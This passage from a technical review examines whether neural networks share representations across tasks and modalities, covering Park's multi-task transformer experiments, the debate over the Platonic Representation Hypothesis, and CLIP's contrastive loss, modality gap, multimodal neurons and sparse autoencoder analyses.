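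The crossing-only models, which failed to learn their task, read the same identifiers in much the same format as the other models, but their CKA with those models was near zero. The common format therefore does not seem to produce the high scores. The amount of training does not explain them either, since every model saw 42 million lines, although the two-task models saw twice as many different lines. Park argues that variety of tasks matters more than quantity of data, because the single-task models also reached high accuracy and their representations had stopped changing after about the first 15% of training.

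The rise in CKA may overstate how much the models changed. According to *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, an abstract on the same experiments, all the models contain a linear map of the world, and training on several tasks amplifies it until it dominates the activations. CKA is very sensitive to this. Suppose two models each store the map in two coordinates with variance $a$, and something of their own in two further coordinates with variance $b$, with no correlation between these private coordinates and anything else. Then

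$$\text{CKA} = \frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

If the map and the private coordinates have equal variance, CKA is 0.5. If the map's variance is 2.4 times larger, CKA is 0.85, even though the private coordinates have not changed. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in comparisons with brain recordings in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. CKA can be high even when a model misses low-variance dimensions that carry information essential to the task. So with a CKA of 0.85, each task could still have some representation of its own.

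These scores all compare separately trained models. To test whether a single model represents a city the same way for all its tasks, Park changed the task name in front of the city's identifier and found that this barely changed the city's vector. This result is better evidence of a shared space than any of the CKA scores. By contrast, the cued recurrent network of Vafidis and colleagues kept a separate region for each of its two questions, probably because each question needed only one combination of the two variables, while all of Park's tasks need a city's full position.

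Finally, Park trained a model on all seven tasks. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, showed a recognisable map of the world in this model's activations. Unlike a probe, this method finds the map without using the coordinates.

The crossing task gives separate evidence that models use what they learn from one task in another. Models trained on crossing alone learned the format of the answers but did no better than chance, whereas models trained on crossing and any one other task learned both tasks. Park suggests that the model learns the coordinates from the other task and then uses them for crossing, much like Caruana's eavesdropping. Training on several tasks may also help more generally. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found that it shortens the long periods in which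 a transformer barely improves, making each task easier to learn.

### Adding Atlantis

If all seven tasks use one map, a model should need to learn a new city's position only once. Park tested this by inventing 100 cities in a region of the Atlantic called Atlantis and fine-tuning the seven-task model on 100,000 examples of a single task involving them. The data also included 20,000 of the original examples, to prevent forgetting, and 256 examples of each task without Atlantis cities. Park then tested the model on Atlantis in all seven tasks.

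Errors in degrees and errors in distance are not comparable, so Park converted them to a common scale. For tasks with numerical answers,

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{\log(e_{\text{before}}/e_{\text{after}})}{\log(e_{\text{before}}/e_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

where $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are the errors on Atlantis before and after fine-tuning, and $e_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the original model's error on ordinary cities. If the error on Atlantis falls from 1,000 to 100 and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the improvement is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the model handles Atlantis as well as anywhere else. The other three tasks use a similar scale based on accuracy.

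The outcome depended heavily on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning on angles improved answers about Atlantis in every task, while fine-tuning on distances taught the model almost nothing about the new cities except distances to them. Averaged over four seeds, transfer from one task to another tended to be better when models trained separately on those two tasks had similar representations. This correlation is weak but surprising, since the fine-tuned model had learned all the tasks together and seemed to have one map for all of them.

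Park calls a task divergent if models trained on it alone have low CKA with models trained on other tasks. Distance was the only divergent task. To test whether it did harm or just failed to help, Park fine-tuned models on all 21 pairs of tasks. The examples in a pair never contradict each other, so the model should do at least as well on each task as it did with the better of the two alone. For example, if angle examples raise the compass score to 0.6 and distance examples raise it to 0.1, the two together should raise it to about 0.6. Pairs without distance roughly met this expectation. Several pairs with distance fell clearly short, so adding correct information about the new cities made the model worse at using those cities.

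Park fitted a probe to these models' activations for 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to estimate the positions of the Atlantis cities. The probe placed them fairly accurately when the model had been fine-tuned on angle and compass, but failed completely after fine-tuning on distance and perimeter. Across all pairs of tasks, the errors were nearly ten times larger when the pair included distance.

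A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other region, so a cluster of cities in mid-ocean is not inherently hard to represent. A model with about four times as many parameters still did worse with distance, so lack of capacity is probably not the cause.

### Why a shared map can fail to update

Park's explanation is that the distance task also uses "hidden spaces", directions that neither the probe nor the principal components reveal, and that fine-tuning on distance stores the new cities there. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose distance answers depend on $x + 3h$, where $x$ is a city's position on the shared map and $h$ is a coordinate that the other tasks ignore. A new city starts with both at zero, and the correct answer requires $x + 3h = 1$. Gradient descent changes each coordinate in proportion to its weight, so it reaches $x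 = 0.1$ and $h = 0.3$. Distance answers are now correct, but any task that depends on $x$ alone needs $x = 1$ and has received only a tenth of that correction.

On this interpretation, the model uses a shared map to answer questions about the old cities, but learns the new ones mostly outside it. Park describes this as modularity in the forward pass, which computes answers, without modularity in the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights. So the fact that every task uses the map doesn't mean that new knowledge will reach every task. Similarly, facts edited in a model's text processing can fail to appear in the images it generates.

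This account is still a hypothesis. The probe shows that the new cities are not on the map, but it does not show where they are or which components use them. The simplified case explains why distance examples do not help other tasks, but not why they undo some of the benefit of another task's examples. Park describes the link between divergence and poor transfer as a correlation. Distance is the only divergent task among the seven, so some other property of it could be responsible for the poor transfer.

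In a follow-up, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) intervened on the representation directly. They trained 278 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data, then fine-tuned each on a new task, which was to find the signed angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups. The models finished pretraining with nearly the same loss, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

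Yang and Park tested whether the map was responsible by adding each city's true coordinates to the residual stream, through a learned linear transformation, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities left accuracy at 17%, so the gain came from the correct geometry and not just from having a consistent vector for each city.

They also pretrained models on data in which no example combined a city in the Americas with one elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps, even though the tasks and the network were the same for both groups of cities. Fine-tuning on all seven tasks with mixed examples supplied the missing relations, but it blurred the maps into each other without joining them, and accuracy on the new task's mixed questions stayed around 11%. Training the model to imitate the layer-5 activations of another model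 that had a single map joined the two maps and raised accuracy. The network could therefore represent a joint map, but fine-tuning on the missing relations did not produce one. This is a problem for any plan to train a model on two kinds of data separately and connect them afterwards.

### Beyond one small world

These results all come from small transformers of one design, working on one modality, in a world where two numbers fully describe each city. Yang and Park reproduced part of their result in Pythia, a family of small open language models. Imitating the deep-layer activations of a better seed raised a 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on questions that combine two separately learned facts from 22% to 40%. Larger models show a similar pattern in their behaviour. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of giving new findings about cancer treatments to language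 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. With most methods, the models could recall a finding and recognise it when reworded. Transfer was limited when the question reversed the order of the treatments, and no method meaningfully improved the models' ability to reason with the finding or apply it in a recommendation. The study did not examine activations, so the cause may be different from the one in Park's models.

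Direct edits to activations can transfer more easily than training does. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on lists of moves from two versions of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by enclosing them. In the standard game, captured discs change colour. In one variant they disappear, and the rules for legal moves differ too. The researchers fitted probes for the contents of each square in each game. The two games' probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, but adding a direction from the standard game to the activations changed the model's predicted moves in the variant nearly as well as the variant's own direction did. This is compatible with Park's result, because the edit adds a direction that the model already uses, whereas fine-tuning can lead to a different one.

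A second experiment by Chawla and colleagues is closer to the case of two modalities. Both games had the same rules, but in one the tokens for the squares were scrambled, so the model received the same content in two unrelated codes. The probe directions for the two codes were no more similar than chance, with a cosine of about 0.03. After a rotation fitted to align them, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. The researchers then gave the model moves in one code and rotated its activations partway through, using a single rotation fitted to paired activations from both codes. When they did this at any layer but the last, the model predicted the corresponding moves in the other code almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions were far worse than random guessing.

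One jointly trained model had thus learned the same structure twice, in different directions. CKA ignores rotations, so it could not have shown that the directions differed, and a steering vector from one code would not have had its intended effect in the other. However, each training sequence used only one code, so no example linked the two, whereas captioned photographs link text to images.

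## Vision and language models trained separately

The Othello model did not learn common directions for two codes even though it was trained on both. Vision and language models trained separately can test the converse, whether two networks can arrange the same content in similar ways without being trained together. If they can, the similarity must come from their data or from something general about training, and finding it in a jointly trained model would be weak evidence that joint training produced it.

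### The 2024 experiment

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to vision transformers of various sizes and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the vision models had learned from images alone, including DINOv2 and masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches. Others had learned to classify labelled photographs. They also included CLIP, which learns from captions and so wasn't trained separately from language. For each pair of models, they computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours for every combination of layers and kept the highest score.

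The score rose roughly linearly with a language model's ability to predict text, and better vision models also scored higher. CLIP aligned best, but fine-tuning it on image classification reduced its alignment. The scores reached only 0.16, which means that the two models shared on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, against 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. With CKA they found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality.

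In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros objected that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, while most data has features that are hard to translate. Phillip Isola, the senior member of Huh's team, replied that the similarities between models explain more than their differences.

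The neighbour score suggests that the two models group items in partly the same way, which is a relational counterpart of relative alignment. None of the four senses of "shared" applies directly, because all four concern vectors in one space and these models have no common coordinates.

### Larger comparison sets

With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models can pick the same neighbours because there are few alternatives. If the set contains few vehicles, both models will match a photograph or caption of a car with whatever other vehicle is there. In a set of a million, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching much larger sets for neighbours of the original 1,024 items.

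For DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so adding items doesn't automatically cause such a fall. The score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, which is ten in 15 million. But identical representations would agree at every scale, and most of the remaining matches that Koepke and colleagues examined were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

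When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the set grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the 2024 experiment had measured this coarser kind of agreement. Likewise, the trend with language-model ability disappeared with ten neighbours out of a million and returned when they counted the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues found similar falls in the score for text paired with video and with audio.

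*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. When the number of neighbours is fixed at ten, enlarging the set brings the tenth neighbour closer, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. On sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs, each doubling lowered the typical score by about a third for vision-language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models, and under 1% for language models that differed only in their random seed, whereas unrelated models would lose half their score. These figures support both sides, since the test does become finer as the set grows, but vision-language pairs lose much more agreement than pairs within one modality.

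Koepke and colleagues also separated coarse from fine structure using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes. They had a model write captions of up to 500 words, then calculated the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. For the average positions of classes, the correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Across all images, the correlation for vision-language pairs was only 51–58% of that for vision pairs, but within single classes it was 77–85%.

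The researchers conclude that the modalities share coarse structure but organise fine structure differently. The neighbour scores fit this well, but the correlations fit it less well because, relative to vision pairs, agreement within classes was about as good as agreement between class averages. Longer captions raised the correlations only up to about 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't be the whole explanation.

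Real images and captions also don't match one to one, although the score is based on that assumption. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 captions for each image, or 12 images for each caption, the score fell even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, because an item's nearest neighbour may now be another version of the same item in one modality but not in the other.

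### Newer models, cleaner captions and particular layers

Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend toward better alignment with vision mostly levelled off in models newer than those of 2024. If scale drives convergence, the trend should have continued. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than those models' own average did. On two measures closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued.

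Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the captions. They measured the alignment of 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer model trained on images. On the Wikipedia set, whose captions they describe as short and noisy, alignment had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.66 on DOCCI, which has long, careful descriptions written by people. Cutting these descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59, so length alone does not explain the difference. Alignment on DOCCI did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics problems, which depend less on knowledge of the visible world.

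This counters the claim that the trend has stopped, but only for coarse neighbourhoods, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. It also complicates Efros's objection, because noise in the Wikipedia captions would make alignment look weaker than it is.

There may be more efficient ways to get alignment than increasing scale. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on the texts that accompany 940 million web images. It scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. Part of the advantage may come from the data, since such texts probably describe visible things more often than ordinary text does.

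Herbst and colleagues also compared the models layer by layer. On the Wikipedia set, the score for DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B peaked at 0.143, between DINOv3's layer 21 and Qwen3-8B's layer 30. The final layers were never the best match. Keeping only about 100 principal components of each representation preserved most of the alignment, but keeping far fewer destroyed it. The language models' full vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

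Herbst and colleagues suggest that the remaining dimensions mainly hold noise or information specific to one modality. The ImageNet results favour modality-specific information. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, with only the three strongest components, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Agreement between models of the same modality did not fall like this, so the weaker components contain real structure that is ordered differently in the other modality.

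### Local neighbourhoods or global geometry

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction for chance to 204 vision-language pairs from the 2024 experiment. After each shuffle, they searched all layers again for the best match. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the models matched in which items were close but not in how close they were.

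The paper that proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis concluded that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, but found little evidence that their global geometry converges. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, since models with identical geometry must also have identical neighbourhoods.

*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes the second half of this conclusion. The average CKA of two layers with shuffled items is

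$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A d_B}}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their vectors vary substantially. The layers with the highest chance level need not be the ones that match best, yet they largely set the threshold for the whole model.

Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.30 with some vision model, and its most variable layer gives a chance level of 0.10. A larger language model reaches 0.35, but one of its other layers has four times the effective dimension, which doubles the chance level to 0.20. With these chance levels as thresholds, the corrected scores are (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.22 for the small model and (0.35 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.19 for the larger one. The correction therefore ranks the larger model lower, even if its best layer is well aligned and has a low chance level of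 its own.

Something similar happened in the first LLaMA family, where correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any of four families. Global convergence therefore remains possible, but the trends are fragile. Two of the families had only three model sizes each. In the BLOOMZ family, omitting a step that clips extreme activations turned positive mid-depth trends strongly negative for both the neighbour score and CKA.

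The same work proposes a Lattice Representation Hypothesis, which holds that studies reach conflicting conclusions because they test for agreement of different strengths. Its main criteria can be put in order, so that perfect agreement on any row below guarantees agreement on the rows above it:

| Criterion | What the two models must agree on |
|---|---|
| Neighbour sets | Which items are nearest to each item |
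| Rankings | The order of all other items by distance from each item |
| Global order | The order of all distances between pairs |
| Geometry up to scale | All distances, apart from one common factor |
| Full geometry | Every distance |

A CKA of 1 requires the criterion in the fourth row. Huh and colleagues tested the criterion in the first row, though their idealised learners satisfy the one in the last. "Lattice" refers to criteria that branch off this order, such as the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. *Structure over Geometry* (You and colleagues) used agreement between such trees as evidence of shared global structure. On vision-language pairs, however, about 88% of the shared links merely joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

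Vision and language models disagree about which distances are longer, as well as about how much longer they are. If two models agreed on the order of all distances and differed only in how much they stretch long ones, CKA would be lower but every neighbour list would stay the same. Such stretching is not the main difference between the models measured. In 136 pairs of pretrained models, replacing a straight-line relation between the two sets of distances with any increasing curve typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch, or less.

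### Displacements between items

All these measures compare distances. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared directions instead. They took 25 vision encoders and 19 language models, reduced each pair to the same number of dimensions, and rescaled the vectors so that they varied equally in every direction. For each pair, they then fitted one rotation, with reflection allowed, on some of the items. On the remaining items, they measured

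$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\; b_i-b_j)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' vectors for item $i$. A value of 1 means that going from "dog" to "cat" is a move in the same direction in both models.

| Pair of models | Displacements between concepts | Displacements between individual items |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Vision and language | 0.49 | 0.31 |

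Untrained networks scored close to zero. DINO, which is trained without captions, scored 0.306 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and CLIP, which is trained with them, scored 0.311, so captions do not explain the result. These averages suggest that the vision and language models share directions only partly, and only after a fitted rotation. A cosine of 0.49 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, and 0.31 to about 72.

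Shang and colleagues emphasise that displacements agree better than the positions of the items themselves, which had a cosine of only 0.25 for concepts in vision-language pairs. Some algebra suggests why:

$$(a_i-a_j)\cdot(b_i-b_j) = a_i\cdot b_i + a_j\cdot b_j - a_i\cdot b_j - a_j\cdot b_i$$

If each model's vectors average to zero, the two mismatched terms roughly cancel out over many pairs. The matched terms and the squared lengths both double, so displacements are about as similar as positions. Shang and colleagues did not centre the vectors when comparing positions, so a constant offset between the models could lower that score without affecting displacements. They found an offset that was nearly the same for every item, and it probably explains most of the advantage of displacements, as in the four-point example of the modality gap, where directions matched but regions did not.

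The result is also compatible with the criticism by Koepke and colleagues. Two randomly chosen concepts usually belong to different broad categories, so most of these displacements concern coarse structure. Shang and colleagues list displacements within a class as an open question.

Similar directions can have different effects on a model's output, so Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, defined directions by their effects. For each word, they estimated which direction at a given layer most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for the classes of 19 vision transformers trained only to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, without any text. They fitted one rotation between the two sets of directions, using almost 600 class names, and tested it on 120 others.

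Adding a rotated word direction to a classifier's image tokens raised the score of the corresponding class above almost all others. Rotated class directions also steered the language model towards the corresponding words. This is causal evidence that separately trained models respond to corresponding directions once a rotation maps one model's coordinates to the other's. It does not show that the models share a mechanism, since the components that respond belong to different networks. The classifiers never received words, but people had chosen the classes, so the labels already sorted the images into categories that have words.

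Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. The more optimistic findings are partly compatible with this, because Murphy and Brostow claim only approximate agreement, and the cosines that Shang and colleagues measured are low enough that a rotation may fail to match a large part of the representations.

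### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why neighbourhoods might agree when distances do not. They propose that each item has a small set of attributes that doesn't depend on the model, and that a model represents the item as a weighted sum of attribute directions plus noise:

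$$f(X) = \sum_{i \in Z(X)} m_i(X)\, A_i + \text{noise}$$

Here $Z(X)$ is the set of attributes of item $X$, $A_i$ is the model's direction for attribute $i$, and $m_i(X)$ is the weight the model gives that attribute for $X$. Models differ in their directions, weights and noise. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the similarity of two items depends mainly on the attributes they share.

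Suppose a dog and a cat share the attributes "animal", "pet" and "furry", a dog and a goldfish share only the first two, and a dog and a car share none. If each shared attribute adds 1 to the dot product, the dog's similarities to the cat, goldfish and car are 3, 2 and 0. In a vision model where "furry" adds 4 and the others still add 1, they are 6, 2 and 0. The dog's neighbours rank in the same order in both cases, but the geometry is different.

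The similarity ranking of two candidates is less certain when both share the same number of attributes with an item. One photograph may match a car's pose and another its make, and which is nearer depends on how much weight a model gives each attribute. If vision models give more weight to pose and language models give more weight to the make, they will agree on coarse distinctions but disagree on fine ones, which is the pattern Koepke and colleagues found.

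To test the proposal, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of image or text representations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Neighbour scores between image and text representations were generally higher for the sparse features than for the original vectors. Text models also aligned better with each other on common words than on rare ones, as expected if more training data reduces the noise.

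The first test is suggestive, but the researchers had discarded features active on more than 10% of items, so part of the gain may come from removing very general components. Just subtracting each model's average vector also improved alignment for every pair. Even if the explanation is right, it implies that the models share attributes, not directions, since each model has its own $A_i$.

### A baseline for joint training

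Herbst and colleagues compared pairs of separately trained vision and language models with models trained jointly to match images and text. On two sets of captioned photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 paired with large text-embedding models had neighbour scores above 0.3, higher than the jointly trained CLIP and SigLIP 2. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a larger jointly trained model, scored higher still. Pairs of models from the same modality scored around 0.5.

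The comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training, because the models also differ in size, data and date. It does show that a neighbour score of 0.3 inside a multimodal model is not evidence that training on both modalities produced the similarity. CLIP and SigLIP 2 do represent images and text in the same coordinates, whereas separately trained models need a map between their coordinates, fitted to matched examples.

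## Image and text encoders trained to match captions

OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together to match images with their captions. This training is meant to produce a shared space, so CLIP should be one of the easiest models to find one in. The two encoders have separate weights and only their outputs are compared, which rules out a common mechanism. The space could still be shared in the other three senses.

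In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but that model learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than one that predicted the caption's words regardless of order. Replacing word prediction with matching images to their captions made learning another four times faster. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of the possible class names. On ImageNet it was as accurate as ResNet-50, an established image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

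### The contrastive loss

CLIP projects each encoder's output linearly into the common space and rescales it to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

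The first fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP also learns, sets how much a given difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

Take a batch of three pairs with these similarities:

| | "A dog" | "A cat" | "A car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
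| Photograph of a cat | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Photograph of a car | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With $\tau$ = 0.1, the first row becomes 3, 2 and 1, and the probability of the right caption is $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^1)$ = 0.67. It is also 0.67 for the cat, and 0.79 for the car. The negative logarithms are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.24. The columns give the same values because the table is symmetric, so the loss is the average of these three numbers, 0.35. Training lowers the loss by raising the numbers on the diagonal relative to the others in the same row and column. CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

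Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01. At 0.01, the similarities in the table give a loss of 0.00003, although the embeddings of the dog photograph and its caption are 73 degrees apart.

### Why the loss permits a modality gap

Adding 0.5 to every number in the table would leave the loss unchanged, since every term in each fraction grows by the same factor. The loss rewards a matched pair for being closer than the mismatched ones, however far apart the pair is in absolute terms, so it does not require images and captions to occupy a common region.

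A modality gap changes the similarities in almost this way. Start with image embeddings $u_i$ and caption embeddings $v_j$ that have no gap. Give every image an extra coordinate $g$ and every caption an extra coordinate $-g$, and shrink the other coordinates so that each vector keeps length 1. The similarities become

$$s'_{ij} = (1-g^2)\,u_i\cdot v_j - g^2$$

The constant $-g^2$ has no effect on the loss, and multiplying the temperature by $1-g^2$ cancels the scaling of the similarities. With $g$ = 0.5, the matched similarity falls from 0.30 to −0.025, but if the temperature falls from 0.1 to 0.075, the loss is still 0.35. The ranking of captions for each image also stays the same. SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP, classifies each image-caption pair separately as matched or mismatched, but it adds a learned constant to every score, which can also offset a shift.

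This explains why training need not remove a gap, but not how one arises. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which first reported the gap, traced it to the start of training. It showed that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so two encoders begin with separate cones. Contrastive training then keeps the modalities apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature.

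Random initialisation cannot be the whole cause of the modality gap. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) simulated an ideal case without the initial separation or the other causes then under discussion, and a gap still appeared by the end of training. They proposed calling it a contrastive gap because they attribute it to the loss rather than to having two modalities. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other explanations, including mismatched pairs, insufficient training, and an imbalance between the information in images and in captions.

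Moving the two groups of embeddings together after training can also increase the loss. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) relates this finding to the view that the gap is a local minimum at low temperatures, where any small change increases the loss. The exact trade in the derivation above avoids this increase only because it also changes the temperature.

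Closing the gap between image and text embeddings does not always help. Two earlier attempts to narrow it after training lowered performance, but retraining CLIP with an extra loss term improved retrieval. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, also point out that the average image embedding and the average text embedding can coincide even when matching images and captions are not aligned.

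### Neurons that respond to a person or an idea

A year before the discovery of the gap, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported striking evidence for shared representations in CLIP. Single neurons in its image encoder respond to one subject in very different forms. One neuron responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

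Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images by hand for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The neuron also responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. In a sample of 50 neurons from the encoder's last convolutional layer, they judged 76% to be interpretable and another 18% to respond to several unrelated things, each interpretable.

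CLIP's errors suggest that it handles pictures of a thing and writing about it in a similar way. CLIP classified a photograph of a meerkat as an iPod, with 95.5% confidence, after researchers wrote "iPod" over it eight times. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons* (2021) describes a finance neuron in CLIP that responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". It reports that forcing this neuron to fire can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

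However, these tests presented words only as images, which the image encoder had learned to read, and did not use the text encoder. The neurons are evidence of a common mechanism for photographs, drawings and visible writing within one encoder. They do not show whether the image and text encoders represent Spider-Man similarly.

Single neurons also don't show everything CLIP represents. Most of the people it recognises have no dedicated neuron. It can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that this information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complex shape. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such directions without researchers having to specify in advance what to look for.

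### What sparse autoencoders find

Let $d_1, \dots, d_m$ be the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, usually many more than the embedding has dimensions. The autoencoder approximates each embedding $x$ as follows:

$$z = \Pi(Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

The encoder weights $W$ and $b$ give each feature a score, and $\Pi$ sets all but the highest scores to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$. Because only a few features are active at once, each one often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "red" or "two women".

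Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of captioned photographs. The embeddings came from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, the last of which learns by predicting image patches and text in sequence. For each feature, they calculated a modality score, the share of its average activation that comes from images:

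$$\text{modality score}_j = \frac{\text{mean } z_j \text{ on images}}{\text{mean } z_j \text{ on images} + \text{mean } z_j \text{ on text}}$$

A feature that both modalities use equally scores 0.5. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and these one-modality features accounted for almost all of the total activation.

This seems hard to reconcile with CLIP's success at matching images with captions, but Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many features come in related pairs. Each pair has an image feature and a text feature that tend to fire on matching inputs and point in similar directions. Their bridge score multiplies these two properties, measured as co-activation and cosine similarity. For example, an image feature for surfboards is linked to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

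They also used each feature's direction to classify embeddings as image or text. Many of the most active features did this well, but a substantial number did little better than chance, even though they fired for only one modality. This happens because $\Pi$ keeps only the highest scores. Suppose a "dog" feature scores 0.30 on photographs of dogs and 0.25 on captions about them, and the cutoff is 0.28. The feature will fire only for the photographs, even though the caption embeddings have nearly as large a component along its direction.

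### How much of the split comes from the tool

The four-point example from the first section shows how an autoencoder can hide a common direction completely. The words "dog" and "car" were at (3, 2) and (3, −2), and the photographs at (−3, 2) and (−3, −2). Two different dictionaries reconstruct these points perfectly:

| Dictionary | Features | Active features per input | Features used by both modalities |
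|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per point | word "dog", word "car", dog photograph, car photograph | 1 | none |
| Separate modality and meaning | text, image, dog, car | 2 | dog, car |

An autoencoder trained to use fewer active features will learn the first dictionary, in which every feature belongs to one modality, even though the change from dog to car is identical for words and photographs.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an autoencoder that selects its features one at a time, using an older algorithm called matching pursuit. The algorithm chooses the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. With the second dictionary, it would first choose "text" for the word "dog" and "image" for the photograph. Subtracting these leaves (0, 2) in both cases, so it would choose "dog" next for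 both.

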